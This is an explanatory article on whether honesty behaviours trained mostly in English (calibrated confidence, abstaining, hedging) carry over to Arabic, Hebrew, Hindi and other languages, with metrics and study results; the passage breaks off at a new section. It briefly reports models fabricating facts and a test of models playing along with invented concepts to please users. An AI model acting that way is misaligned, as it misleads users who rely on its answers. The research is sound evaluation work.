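# Whether Honesty and Uncertainty Behaviors Trained in English Carry Over to Other Scripts

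## The trained behaviors, how they are measured, and why script is hard to isolate

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a text piece by piece. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants train them further to match their expressed confidence to their accuracy, to answer "I don't know" when they lack the information, and not to invent facts. Most of the examples in this further training are in English. People also use these assistants in Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi and many other languages, and training that produces these behaviors in English does not guarantee them in other languages.

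Suppose a user asks a model in English what year the Royal Society elected the Indian physicist Satyendra Nath Bose a Fellow, and the model correctly answers 1958. The user then asks the same question in Hindi, in the Devanagari script. The model may answer 1958 again, or it may give a wrong year with no sign of doubt. It may add "perhaps" (*shāyad*) to a wrong year or decline to answer, even though its English answer shows that it has stored the fact. It may also give the right year with so much hedging that the reader disregards it. These outcomes have different causes and harm the reader to different degrees.

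### The three behaviors

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 70% confidence to each of a thousand answers, about 700 of them are correct. Calibration can only be measured over many answers, so the Bose question alone can't show whether a model is calibrated in Hindi.

Abstention means declining to answer because the model does not know. Developers want to prevent the alternative, fabrication, which means stating an invented fact as true. Many researchers call this hallucination. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 treats both as matters of honesty. The company wants the model to answer correctly and to recognize when it does not have an answer. Refusing a harmful request is a different behavior, which Anthropic tests in a separate chapter with separate prompts, and the rate of such refusals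 does not indicate how often the model abstains.

Uncertainty words, such as "I think" or "probably", signal how sure the speaker is. Chat windows normally don't show confidence percentages, so for most users these words are the only sign of how far to trust an answer. A model that estimates its own reliability well can still mislead people if its wording is firmer in Hindi than in English.

### How training instills them

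A model learns these behaviors late in training. Developers first train it on raw text (pretraining), which gives it most of its knowledge and its command of languages. They then train it on a much smaller set of curated material (post-training). *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a study of two open post-training datasets, describes the usual order as supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning, often with extra training in reasoning.

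Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions paired with good answers, which raises the probability it assigns to those answers. To teach abstention this way, developers need questions the model cannot answer, paired with admissions of ignorance, and those questions differ from model to model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta found them for Llama 3. Meta's engineers had the model write a factual question about a passage from its pretraining text. They sampled several answers, then had the model grade each one for informativeness and for correctness against the passage. When the answers were consistently informative and wrong, the model generated a refusal, which became the training example. Meta's stated principle was that post-training should make the model "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge.

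Preference tuning works from comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to one prompt and marks the better one; the collected pairs are the preference data. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, set out the common recipe. Developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number r, so that the answers people chose get higher numbers than the answers they rejected. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

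P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a reward 2 points higher for answer A gives 88%. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised version. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model tuned this way still contains an implicit reward, which is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the starting model.

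Preference data can teach honesty or its opposite. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) encouraged annotators to search the web and check claims, which lets them mark down confident errors. If annotators instead favor answers that merely sound sure, the model will learn to stop saying "I think." Either way, a preference pair doesn't record what the model knew. It rewards certain words, and any link between those words and the model's actual reliability has to emerge from many comparisons. If nearly all of the comparisons are in English, the link may be general ("hedge when unsure") or narrow ("write this English phrase after this kind of English question"), and English tests cannot distinguish the two.

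### How much of the material is English

*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that the data used for early supervised instruction tuning was almost entirely English. Later open datasets are still mostly English. *Fixing It in Post* found that the supervised dataset Tulu was 95.4% English, with Russian next at 1.5%, and that another, SmolTalk, was 99.3% English. For Llama 3, general English made up 82% of the human preference comparisons, and material that Meta labeled multilingual made up 5%. The multilingual share of the supervised examples was 3%. Human annotators supplied 2.4% of that 3%, or about seven in every ten thousand supervised examples. The rest came from older language datasets, the model itself and translated reasoning problems. The seven languages Meta targeted included Hindi but not Arabic or Hebrew.

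Preference data is also skewed toward English. Wang and colleagues compare nine general-purpose preference datasets released between 2022 and 2025, and seven of them are in English only. Their own dataset has 40,476 comparisons. A fifth of these are in 13 other languages, of which Chinese has the most, and none are in Arabic, Hebrew or Hindi. *CAPO* (2025), which proposes a preference-training method for several languages, reports that four earlier teams had built multilingual preference datasets but released none of them. The cost of collecting preference data explains part of the skew. Wu and colleagues point out that raw text exists in many languages, while preference data in principle needs fresh human judgments, ideally repeated as the model changes.

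Votes from the public are more mixed in language. *mR3* (2025) draws on about 140,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The votes cover 126 languages. English accounts for 52%, Polish for 10%, Russian for 7% and Chinese for 5%, and the other 122 languages share about a quarter.

Recent attempts to broaden the supervised data have mostly stayed within a few scripts. In *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) still describe such datasets as "overwhelmingly English-centric". To address this, they provide half a million examples in English, Italian, French, Spanish and German, all written in Latin script. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project to translate 1,600 languages, started fine-tuning with about 600,000 general examples in ten languages. Of these examples, 53% were in English, and none of the ten languages uses Arabic,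 Hebrew or Devanagari script.

The judgments may also differ in strength. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, the multilingual annotators mostly chose "slightly better", while the annotators of the other parts more often chose "better". Wang and colleagues suspect that this is either because the two firms that supplied the annotators differed or because the multilingual prompts were easier. A developer who kept only the clearer preferences, as Meta did when it trained Llama 3, would discard a larger share of the multilingual comparisons than of the rest.

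All these figures describe open datasets and one model family from 2024. Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Opus 4.6 by source (such as public web pages, contractors, and users who opted in) rather than by language, so outsiders cannot tell from that description how much of its post-training was in English.

### Tokens, layers and where a confidence figure comes from

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and the language model turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through a series of layers, often several dozen, each of which transforms the output of the one before. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Researchers can also read the numbers between layers with a probe,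 a simple classifier, to see whether they differ when the model is about to give a wrong answer. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, use the standard term fertility for the average number of tokens a tokenizer needs per word. A tokenizer built mostly from English text tends to have lower fertility in English than in other languages.

Researchers get a confidence figure from a model in two main ways. One is to use token probabilities. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions, computed how probable each option was as a continuation, and rescaled the results to sum to one. The other is to ask the model for a number, but Huang and colleagues caution that nobody yet understands well whether such numbers truly measure the model's confidence.

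Token probabilities can make a model look less sure in one script than in another only because the tokenizer splits the same answer into more tokens. If an answer is a single token with probability 0.9, the model assigns the whole answer a probability of 0.9. If the same answer takes four tokens in another language, each with probability 0.9, the probability of the whole answer falls to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Huang and colleagues used perplexity, a per-token average, which removes this effect of answer length.

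### Calibration error, discrimination and net score

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap within each group, and weight each gap by the size of the group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on each of 100 questions in English and gets 88 right. All the answers fall into one group, so the error is 2 points. If the model states the same confidence on the same questions in Hindi but gets only 60 right, the error is 30 points. A reader who takes the 90% at face value will be wrong about the answers far more often in Hindi than in English.

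The standard formula for a 95% interval, which Meta also applied to its Llama 3 test scores, gives 88 right out of 100 a margin of about 6 points either way, so the 2-point English gap could be chance. The margin on the Hindi figure is about 10 points, so the 30-point gap there is too large to be chance. ECE also discards the sign of each gap, so an ECE of 30 can come from an overconfident model or an underconfident one.

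Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(confidence if right > confidence if wrong) + ½ × P(the two are equal)

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Calibration and discrimination can move independently, as a few invented cases show.

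| What the model states | Right answers out of 100 | ECE (points) | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% on every question (English) | 88 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 90% on every question (Hindi) | 60 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 60% on every question | 60 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% when right, 80% when wrong | 60 | 38 | 1.0 |

The model that states 60% every time has a perfect calibration score but doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The model in the last row has the worst calibration in the table, yet a user who learned to distrust its "80%" would always judge its answers correctly. A study that reports only one of the two numbers can therefore miss a failure, or report one that simply rescaling the confidence values would fix.

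Neither measure says anything about abstention. For that, Anthropic uses a net score:

Net score = % correct − % incorrect

The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, with abstentions counted as zero. A model that gets 50 questions right, 40 wrong and abstains on 10 scores 10. A more cautious model that gets 40 right, 15 wrong and abstains on 45 scores 25. The first model does better on plain accuracy, where guessing never lowers the score. Under the net score, a guess with probability p of being right gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so answering raises the expected score only when p is above one half.

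On English factual questions, a higher effort setting led Claude Opus 4.6 to give more correct answers but also produced a matching rise in incorrect ones, and its net score fell. Anthropic found the same pattern between two later models. Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5, gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and has a slightly lower net score.

Net scores can mislead when comparing languages, because they also depend on how much a model knows. A model that knows 60 of 100 answers in English and 20 in Hindi, and abstains on the rest, scores 60 and 20 even though it is equally honest in both. A better measure is how often a model abstains on the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The guessing model above abstained on 10 of 50 such questions, or 20%, and the cautious one on 45 of 60, or 75%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a measure of this kind. According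 to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 ranked first among tested models in recalling facts but only 15th on this measure.

### Three possible failures behind one wrong answer

Suppose the model answered the Hindi question about Bose with a wrong year and didn't hedge. One explanation is missing knowledge, meaning that the model cannot produce the fact in Hindi, even if it can in English. This explanation would be supported if the accuracy gap persisted when researchers sampled the question many times or offered 1958 among several options, and if the model's confidence fell along with its accuracy. Missing knowledge is not in itself a failure of honesty, and the right response to it is to abstain. But it makes honesty harder, because the model has to recognize its own ignorance on more questions in Hindi.

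A second explanation is that the model misjudges whether it knows the answer. If so, its confidence stops tracking correctness, and AUROC drops toward 0.5 in Hindi while staying high in English. The drop should appear whether researchers measure confidence from token probabilities, the model's stated numbers or a probe on its layers. A rise in calibration error alone is weaker evidence, because confidence can increase across all answers while less reliable answers still rank below more reliable ones.

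The remaining possibility is poor expression, where the model internally distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones but its text does not show the difference. In that case, token probabilities or a probe would separate right from wrong as well in Hindi as in English, but the wording of the same answers would not, because the model uses the same flat tone throughout or never abstains.

Anthropic tests for this last failure by asking models about invented concepts and theories in two ways. One question asks directly whether the thing exists, and the other assumes it does, for example by asking how people usually apply it. If a model rejects the invention when asked directly but plays along otherwise, Anthropic takes this to mean that the model put the user's apparent wishes above what it believes. Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessor both scored above 96%. The test needs no access to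 the model's internals, so anyone could repeat it in Hindi. Its weakness is that the direct question also prompts the model to consider whether the thing exists. A model that fails only on the indirect question may never have checked, which would be a lapse of self-assessment.

### What changes between English and Arabic

If a study found a calibration error of 5 points in English and 25 in Arabic, script would be the most visible difference between the two tests, but it might be the least important. The tests would also differ in grammar, vocabulary, the amount of training text in each language, how closely each language resembles the one used to train the behaviors, and, if the questions were translated, the quality of the questions.

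Language models have been trained on far more text in English than in other languages. *All Languages Matter* (2023) reports that the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was 92.65% English, 0.03% Arabic and 0.01% Hindi. Nayeem and Rafiei put English at 50–60% of web content but about 90% of the documented training data for GPT-3, Llama 2 and Claude 2, so the training data was more skewed toward English than the web was. Few developers publish such figures. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated them by having open-weight models generate 100,000 texts each and counting the languages. English made up a far larger share of these texts than of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The paper also describes substantially worse performance outside English on tasks that do not depend on local knowledge, such as math problems.

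Script and quantity of text are correlated, though not perfectly. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, used training data with 30 languages in 11 scripts besides its main English part. The amounts varied as they do in real datasets, from 18% of all bytes for Russian to 0.1% for Tamil, a 266-fold range. Russian helps researchers separate script from quantity because it has a non-Latin script and plenty of text. Turkish and Vietnamese help separate script from relatedness to English, since both use Latin letters but neither is related to English. A study that tests only English, French, Arabic and Hindi has no such cases, and no statistical method can separate these factors afterwards.

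Nayeem and Rafiei compared American and British English, which share a script, a grammar and nearly all their vocabulary, so the comparison helps isolate the effect of data quantity. American forms were more common in all six pretraining corpora and all 21 post-training datasets they examined. British forms were less predictable to all ten model versions they tested, in otherwise matching text, even where both texts had the same number of tokens. If a spelling difference such as "colour" versus "color" can shift a model's probabilities, a confidence measure based on those probabilities can shift between English and Arabic for reasons unrelated to the alphabet.

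Translation errors can make a model look overconfident. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in Arabic and answers 100 translated questions with 90% confidence, but 10 of them are so badly translated that the answer key no longer fits. The model gets about 81 right, and the translation errors show up as a 9-point calibration error. Yang and colleagues saw a related effect when they used an English-trained reward to judge answers in Spanish, Russian, German and French. It picked the better answer 61–69% of the time when given the original answers, but 46–48% of the time, no better than chance, when given English translations.

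Apparent translation errors can have another cause. Wu and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on machine-translated examples did much worse than models fine-tuned on examples originally written in the target language. They then translated the original examples into another language and back, which adds translation errors but keeps the subject matter and style. Most of the gap disappeared, so the main problem was that the machine-translated examples came from a different kind of text.

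Researchers can avoid translation by writing or collecting questions separately in each language. Anthropic did this when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 in 12 languages, including Hebrew and Hindi. The questions came from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, and Anthropic asked each question only in that language. The Hebrew and Hindi questions therefore differ, so a lower net score in Hebrew may only mean that the Hebrew questions were harder. Languages written in two scripts come closest to a clean comparison because the words and the question stay the same, but one script usually has far more training text than the other.

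## Confidence and accuracy compared across languages

Researchers ask one model the same questions in each language and check whether its confidence falls along with its accuracy. This avoids unequal difficulty between languages, but not poor translation.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence figure

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MlingConf*, compared three methods on the same answers. One uses the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. To remove the effect of answer length, Xue and colleagues took the geometric mean of the N token probabilities:

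confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The probability a model assigns to its full answer reflects how predictable the wording is as well as how likely the fact is, so a fluent wrong answer can score high. On multiple-choice questions, researchers can avoid this by using only the probability of the letter the model picks.

In another method, known as P(True), researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and measure the probability the model assigns to the word "True". The last method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This requires no access to probabilities, so it also works on models available only through a chat window.

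No method was best in every case. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, both ways of asking the model for its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did (AUROC of about 0.70 against 0.65). With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, token probabilities did better (0.74 against 0.62 and 0.63). The size of a gap between languages may therefore depend on the method used.

### Eight model families, English against the rest

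Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, ran the broadest of these comparisons. They tested eight families of open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) on two human-translated tests. MMMLU has exam questions in 15 languages, and Belebele tests reading comprehension in 122 language variants. Each prompt included eight solved examples in the language of the question, and confidence was measured as the probability the model assigned to the answer letter it chose.

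Calibration error (ECE) on MMMLU was higher outside English in seven of the eight model families. The exception, Olmo3, was badly calibrated in English too. Llama 3.1 had the widest gap, with an average error of 23.1 points in other languages against 4.6 in English. Discrimination (AUROC) was lower outside English in all eight families, by 0.06 to 0.16. Zhou and colleagues also resampled the questions to estimate how much the figures could vary by chance. The English and non-English ranges were separate in seven families for AUROC but only five for ECE, so the evidence for lower discrimination is stronger.

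| Model and language (MMMLU) | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, English | 61.2 | 4.6 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1, Arabic | 38.2 | 33.1 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 39.9 | 28.3 | 0.62 |
| Aya, English | 57.4 | 20.7 | 0.75 |
| Aya, Arabic | 45.2 | 28.4 | 0.71 |
| Aya, Hindi | 42.3 | 30.2 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5, English | 65.6 | 15.8 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5, Arabic | 54.9 | 14.3 | 0.67 |
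| Qwen2.5, Hindi | 33.9 | 28.7 | 0.72 |

Aya, Cohere's multilingual model, is overconfident in every language, including English. Llama 3.1 is underconfident outside English. In Arabic, its confidence averaged 29.5% while its accuracy was 38.2%. Its confidence in Arabic also differed little between right answers (31.7% on average) and wrong ones (28.0%), a gap of less than 4 points, compared with 24 points in English. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is about as well calibrated in Arabic as in English, but its AUROC is 0.11 lower in Arabic.

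Zhou and colleagues suggest that pretraining on more languages narrows the calibration gap. They cite a gap of 5.5 points for Qwen2.5, which was pretrained on 29 languages, and 1.6 points for Qwen3, which was pretrained on 119. Qwen3 also had twice as much training text, so the number of languages may not be the cause. The gap in discrimination did not narrow (0.08 for Qwen2.5, 0.09 for Qwen3).

The expected calibration errors (ECE) that Zhou and colleagues report are better compared with each other than with those of other studies, because at least one is higher than the usual weighted formula allows. Under that formula, ECE cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Mistral's reported Brier score in Hindi is 0.062, which caps its ECE at 25 points, but the reported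 ECE is 39.8. Giving every confidence band equal weight, however few answers it holds, could produce such a number. Llama 3.1's miscalibration, measured as average accuracy minus average confidence, is 6.7 points outside English and 2.5 in English.

Some of Llama 3.1's apparent uncertainty may also come from the test format. Its average confidence in Chinese was 23.2%. If the four options' probabilities summed to one, the largest would be at least 25%, so the model must have put some probability on tokens other than the four letters. Its Chinese accuracy on MMMLU was 23.1%, below chance, but it answered 76.5% and 81.2% of Belebele questions correctly in the two Chinese scripts. It can therefore read Chinese, and something about the MMMLU prompt or scoring failed.

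### Script, amount of text and accuracy

In the paper, Llama 3.1's calibration error averages 16.3 points in Latin-script languages and 27.4 in the others. The paper counts Swahili and Yoruba as non-Latin, though both use Latin letters. Moving them to the Latin-script group changes the averages to 16.2 and 31.2, which widens the gap. For Aya, the same correction gives 27.0 points in Latin script and 25.5 in other scripts, so the script effect disappears.

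Grouping the languages by the amount of available text gives the opposite pattern. Llama 3.1's error was nearly the same in low-resource languages (23.0) as in high-resource ones (21.7), while Aya's was higher in low-resource languages (29.6) than in high-resource ones (24.3). Fifteen languages are too few to settle which factor matters more. Across Belebele's languages, Llama 3.1 discriminated better in those with more pages in Common Crawl, with a rank correlation of 0.66.

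Belebele also allows a comparison between languages at roughly equal accuracy. Llama 3.1 correctly answered between 77% and 80% of 400 questions in each of the languages below.

| Llama 3.1 on Belebele | Script | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hebrew | Hebrew | 77.2 | 17.2 | 0.77 |
| Turkish | Latin | 78.2 | 8.5 | 0.79 |
| Persian | Arabic | 79.2 | 8.5 | 0.78 |
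| Arabic | Arabic | 79.5 | 11.8 | 0.74 |

In English the model got 87.8% right, with a calibration error of 4.0 and an AUROC of 0.88. Hebrew has twice the calibration error of Turkish at almost the same accuracy, but this does not appear to be an effect of script, because Persian, which is written in Arabic script, matches Turkish. Belebele includes Arabic and Hindi in both native and romanized script, and the paper lists two results for each without labeling the script. The Arabic row in the table is presumably the native-script result, since the other Arabic result has 29.8% accuracy, which is close to guessing. The two Hindi results are 67.0% accuracy with an error of 14.0, and 57.0% with an error of 4.7.

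### Answers in the model's own words

Zhou and colleagues then had Llama 3.1 write its answers to 500 factual questions in each of seven languages and 250 math problems in each of eight. None of these languages was Arabic, Hebrew or Hindi. Averaged over four ways of measuring confidence, calibration error on the factual questions was 17.6 points in English and 35.4 in the other languages. On the math problems, it was 14.7 points in English and 30.1 in the other languages.

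In Bengali math, the most extreme case, the model solved 14% of the problems and its calibration error, measured by token probability, was 73 points. With accuracy that low, an error that large means the model was heavily overconfident. The direction of its error outside English depended on the task, since it had looked underconfident when it only had to pick a letter.

P(True) was an exception on the math problems, where its error was 11.0 in English and 12.6 in the other languages. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the follow-up question, which was always worded in English. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap was 12.5 points on the factual questions, which used the same English wording.

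### Confidence read from earlier layers

Researchers normally take a model's confidence from its last layer. Zhou and colleagues measured confidence at the earlier layers by applying the step that turns the last layer's output into token probabilities to each of them. They then recorded how much probability each layer gave to the model's actual answer, which they kept fixed across layers.

In English, calibration improved with depth and was best at the last layer. In most other languages, it was best a few layers earlier, starting at about layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3.1, and then worsened. For Hindi, the calibration error at layer 29 was more than 16 points lower than at the last layer. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in all eight families and in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

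In the 70-billion-parameter model, AUROC averaged over languages was 0.85 at the best earlier layer but only 0.65 at the last layer. The model apparently has a usable signal of whether its answers are right but loses much of it before the output. Aya did not show this pattern, since its best-calibrated layer separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than its last layer did (0.67 against 0.68).

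Zhou and colleagues attribute the gaps to English-heavy training, which they think reshapes the last layers around English output. They point out that the middle and later layers represent meaning in a form shared across languages, and that the models with the most English-centered post-training have the largest gaps. This evidence is correlational, and a direct test would compare one model before and after such training, as Huang and colleagues did for instruction tuning.

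LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble) is a correction based on this finding. For each language, it uses a set of questions with known answers to find the layers that are better calibrated than the final layer, then averages the probabilities from those layers. On MMMLU, LACE without its optional rescaling step cut Llama 3.1's average error from 22.4 points to 6.0 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73. For Aya, it cut the error from 24.4 to 11.4 and left AUROC unchanged.

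LACE needs no retraining, but it requires answered questions in every language. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 per language and found nearly the same layers with 500. The benefit was smaller when the model wrote its answers. On factual questions, LACE lowered the non-English error from 25.7 to 21.1 but raised the English error from 15.5 to 18.2.

### Why calibration can fail while discrimination holds

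Xue and colleagues found a more hopeful pattern than Zhou and colleagues. They tested models in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai on questions about trivia, science, common sense and math. GPT-4 translated the questions, and the team discarded any whose versions did not match in meaning. Averaged over the three confidence methods, GPT-3.5's AUROC stayed between 0.68 and 0.71 in all five languages. Its calibration error was 23 points in English, about 30 in French, Chinese and Japanese, and 41 in Thai. Llama 3.1's AUROC also varied little, from 0.64 to 0.68. Its calibration error was about 23 points in both English and French, and near 34 in the other three languages.

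Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model can't explain why one found a large loss of discrimination and the other almost none. The teams used different questions and measured confidence differently, and most of Xue and colleagues' questions required a written answer instead of a multiple-choice letter. Neither result establishes how the model behaves in general.

The two measures can give different results because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. Suppose that a model's English answers with 90%, 70% and 50% confidence are right 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, while its Thai answers at the same confidence levels are right 60%, 40% and 20% of the time. In Thai, the model's more confident answers are still more reliable, so it can still rank its answers usefully, but its confidence is 30 points too high at every level, which could be corrected by subtracting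 30 points from each value.

Temperature scaling does roughly this with a single number. A model computes a raw score z for each option before turning the scores into probabilities, and the method divides all the scores by a temperature T first:

p(option i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. With two options and T = 2, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%, and 99% becomes about 91%. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose T by trying values on a few hundred questions with known answers, which takes far fewer resources than retraining. Changing the temperature cannot fix a wrong order, because rescaling adds no information about which answers are right.

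Using one temperature for all languages is often not enough to calibrate a model. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it lowered Aya's calibration error from 24.4 to 15.4 points, because Aya was overconfident in every language. It did not help Llama 3.1, whose error rose from 22.4 to 23.4 points.

English also loses its advantage on questions about other cultures. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions about the society, geography and culture of Britain and the United States, France, China, Japan and Thailand, and translated each set into the other languages. Llama 3.1 was generally most accurate on each set in that culture's language, and its token probabilities were most reliable there too. The team then told the model to identify which culture a question was about and answer in the matching language. Overall accuracy rose to 79.5%, from 77.7% with English throughout, and calibration error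 fell from 12.2 to 10.3 points. The gain over English is small, but a Thai speaker asking about Thailand may well get a more reliable answer in Thai, even if the model does better in English on general knowledge.

### An English threshold applied to Arabic and Hindi

Miscalibration does direct harm when software acts on the confidence figure. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, studied decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each option in a decision, such as which department should handle a request or whether a message is harmful. An application accepts the top option if its probability is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a person or a stronger model. Du and colleagues tested 25 leading open-weight decision models, with 26 to 57 billion parameters, in 14 languages on about 25,600 parallel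 items.

All 25 models were less accurate in every other language than in English. In English, confidence exceeded accuracy by only 0.4 points. In the other languages, accuracy was 3.5 points lower on average, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. On knowledge questions, the closest of these tasks to factual honesty, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3.

Du and colleagues then set each model's threshold so that 95% of its accepted English answers were correct, and applied the same threshold to the other languages.

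| Average of 25 decision models | Arabic | Hindi | All 13 languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in accuracy from English (points) | −4.1 | −4.8 | −3.5 |
| Change in confidence from English (points) | −1.8 | −2.9 | −1.8 |
| Accepted answers that are right, English threshold (%) | 92.4 | 91.3 | 92.6 |
| AUROC on the English version of the items | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| AUROC in the language | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
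| Answers accepted if the language gets its own 95% threshold (%) | 72.2 | 70.8 | 73.4 |

Nearly 9% of the accepted answers are thus wrong in Hindi, compared with 5% in English, and nothing in the application shows users the difference. A separate threshold for Hindi restores 95% accuracy among accepted answers, but the system then accepts 71% of Hindi answers, compared with 86% in English. A person or a second model has to handle the remaining Hindi answers.

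With 500 answered items per language, a separate temperature for each language lowered the average calibration error from 4.1 points to 2.9. A temperature fitted on English items overcorrected, leaving the models 2.1 points underconfident in the other languages. No single temperature helped the two models built on Qwen3.5.

Du and colleagues also ran 81 training experiments to find what causes the lag in confidence. Before any fine-tuning, Google's Gemma 4 was about equally confident in all languages although its accuracy varied, so its overconfidence was 3.0 points higher outside English. Fine-tuning on 13 languages besides English cut that gap to 1.1 points. For Qwen3.8, fine-tuning on English alone cut the gap from 2.5 points to 0.9, which suggests that some calibration learned in English carries over. English-only fine-tuning reduced Gemma 4's gap by 0.9 points, which is within the range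 the team treats as noise.

Results differed a good deal between human and machine translations. On one test of logical inference, the models got 78.2% right in the human Arabic translation, 87.9% in a language model's translation of the same items, and 91.2% in English. Overconfidence in Arabic was 5.8 points on the human version and 0.6 on the machine version. Accuracy in Hindi showed the same pattern, at 78.3% and 88.2% respectively. Du and colleagues conclude that machine-translated tests understate the gap with English, probably because they stay close to the English. However, errors in the human translations would also produce this difference, in which case the human versions overstate the gap. The same doubt applies to Xue and colleagues' machine-translated questions.

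### Sharing out a larger model

Many services save money by answering with a small model and sending only the hard questions to a larger one. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, simulated this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu with three pairs of models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. The system pooled the questions from all four languages and sent the larger model the half on which the small model was least confident. If the small model's confidence is too high in some language, speakers of that language get the larger model less often than they should.

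On average, the system sent on 44% of the English questions, 51% of the Hindi, 52% of the Urdu and 53% of the Bangla. Hossen and colleagues compared this pooled approach with equal quotas, which send on half the questions in every language. English accuracy was 61.1% with pooling and 62.5% with equal quotas, while Hindi accuracy was 51.9% with pooling and 51.6% with equal quotas. Pooling therefore gave English speakers less accurate answers than equal quotas did, though theirs were still the most accurate of any language by about 9 points.

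Individual results varied widely around the averages. On reading comprehension, the Qwen3 pair sent 28% of the English questions and 59% of the Hindi ones to the larger model, while the Llama 3.2 pair sent 42% and 43%. No language consistently received the fewest referrals. Bangla did in three of the nine combinations of model pair and test, and Hindi did in none.

The two systems use confidence differently, so this result need not conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that speakers of other languages were worse off. A fixed threshold requires the confidence value itself to be accurate, whereas a pooled ranking requires only that Hindi answers look less certain than English ones by about the right amount. Even if confidence falls only half as much as accuracy from English to Hindi, the ranking still sends more Hindi questions to the larger model.

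Confidence scores can also rank answers poorly. On a difficult knowledge test, the small models' confidence was almost useless for finding the errors that the larger model would have corrected, with an average AUROC of 0.51. The AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.53 in Hindi and from 0.47 to 0.58 in English. Even in the most confident fifth of the answers, the small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time.

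### How far the comparisons reach

Most of these figures come from multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is always listed and the model must choose. Such tests cannot show whether the model would otherwise have invented an answer or admitted it didn't know. Users also don't see the probabilities in an ordinary chat, so a developer could fully correct them in Hebrew without changing what a Hebrew speaker reads. Apart from GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, the models are open and far smaller than the leading assistants of late 2026.

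Differences in accuracy complicate every comparison of calibration error between languages. If a well-calibrated model is less accurate in another language but equally confident, its calibration error is larger there. Near chance accuracy, the error can instead be smaller, because low confidence easily matches the accuracy of guessing. Llama 3.1's calibration error on MMMLU was 13.9 points in French but 8.2 in Yoruba, where its accuracy was 27.4%, close to chance. Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration where accuracy is at or below chance. Their advice would exclude Mistral's results in Arabic (4.5% accuracy) and Hindi (1.6%), but its non-English average includes both.

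## Tests of truthfulness and fabrication outside English

When a test requires written answers instead of multiple choice, a model can repeat a common falsehood, invent a fact or reply "I don't know." Human judges are expensive, so most researchers evaluate these answers with another language model, which may also work less well outside English.

### Common misconceptions in five languages

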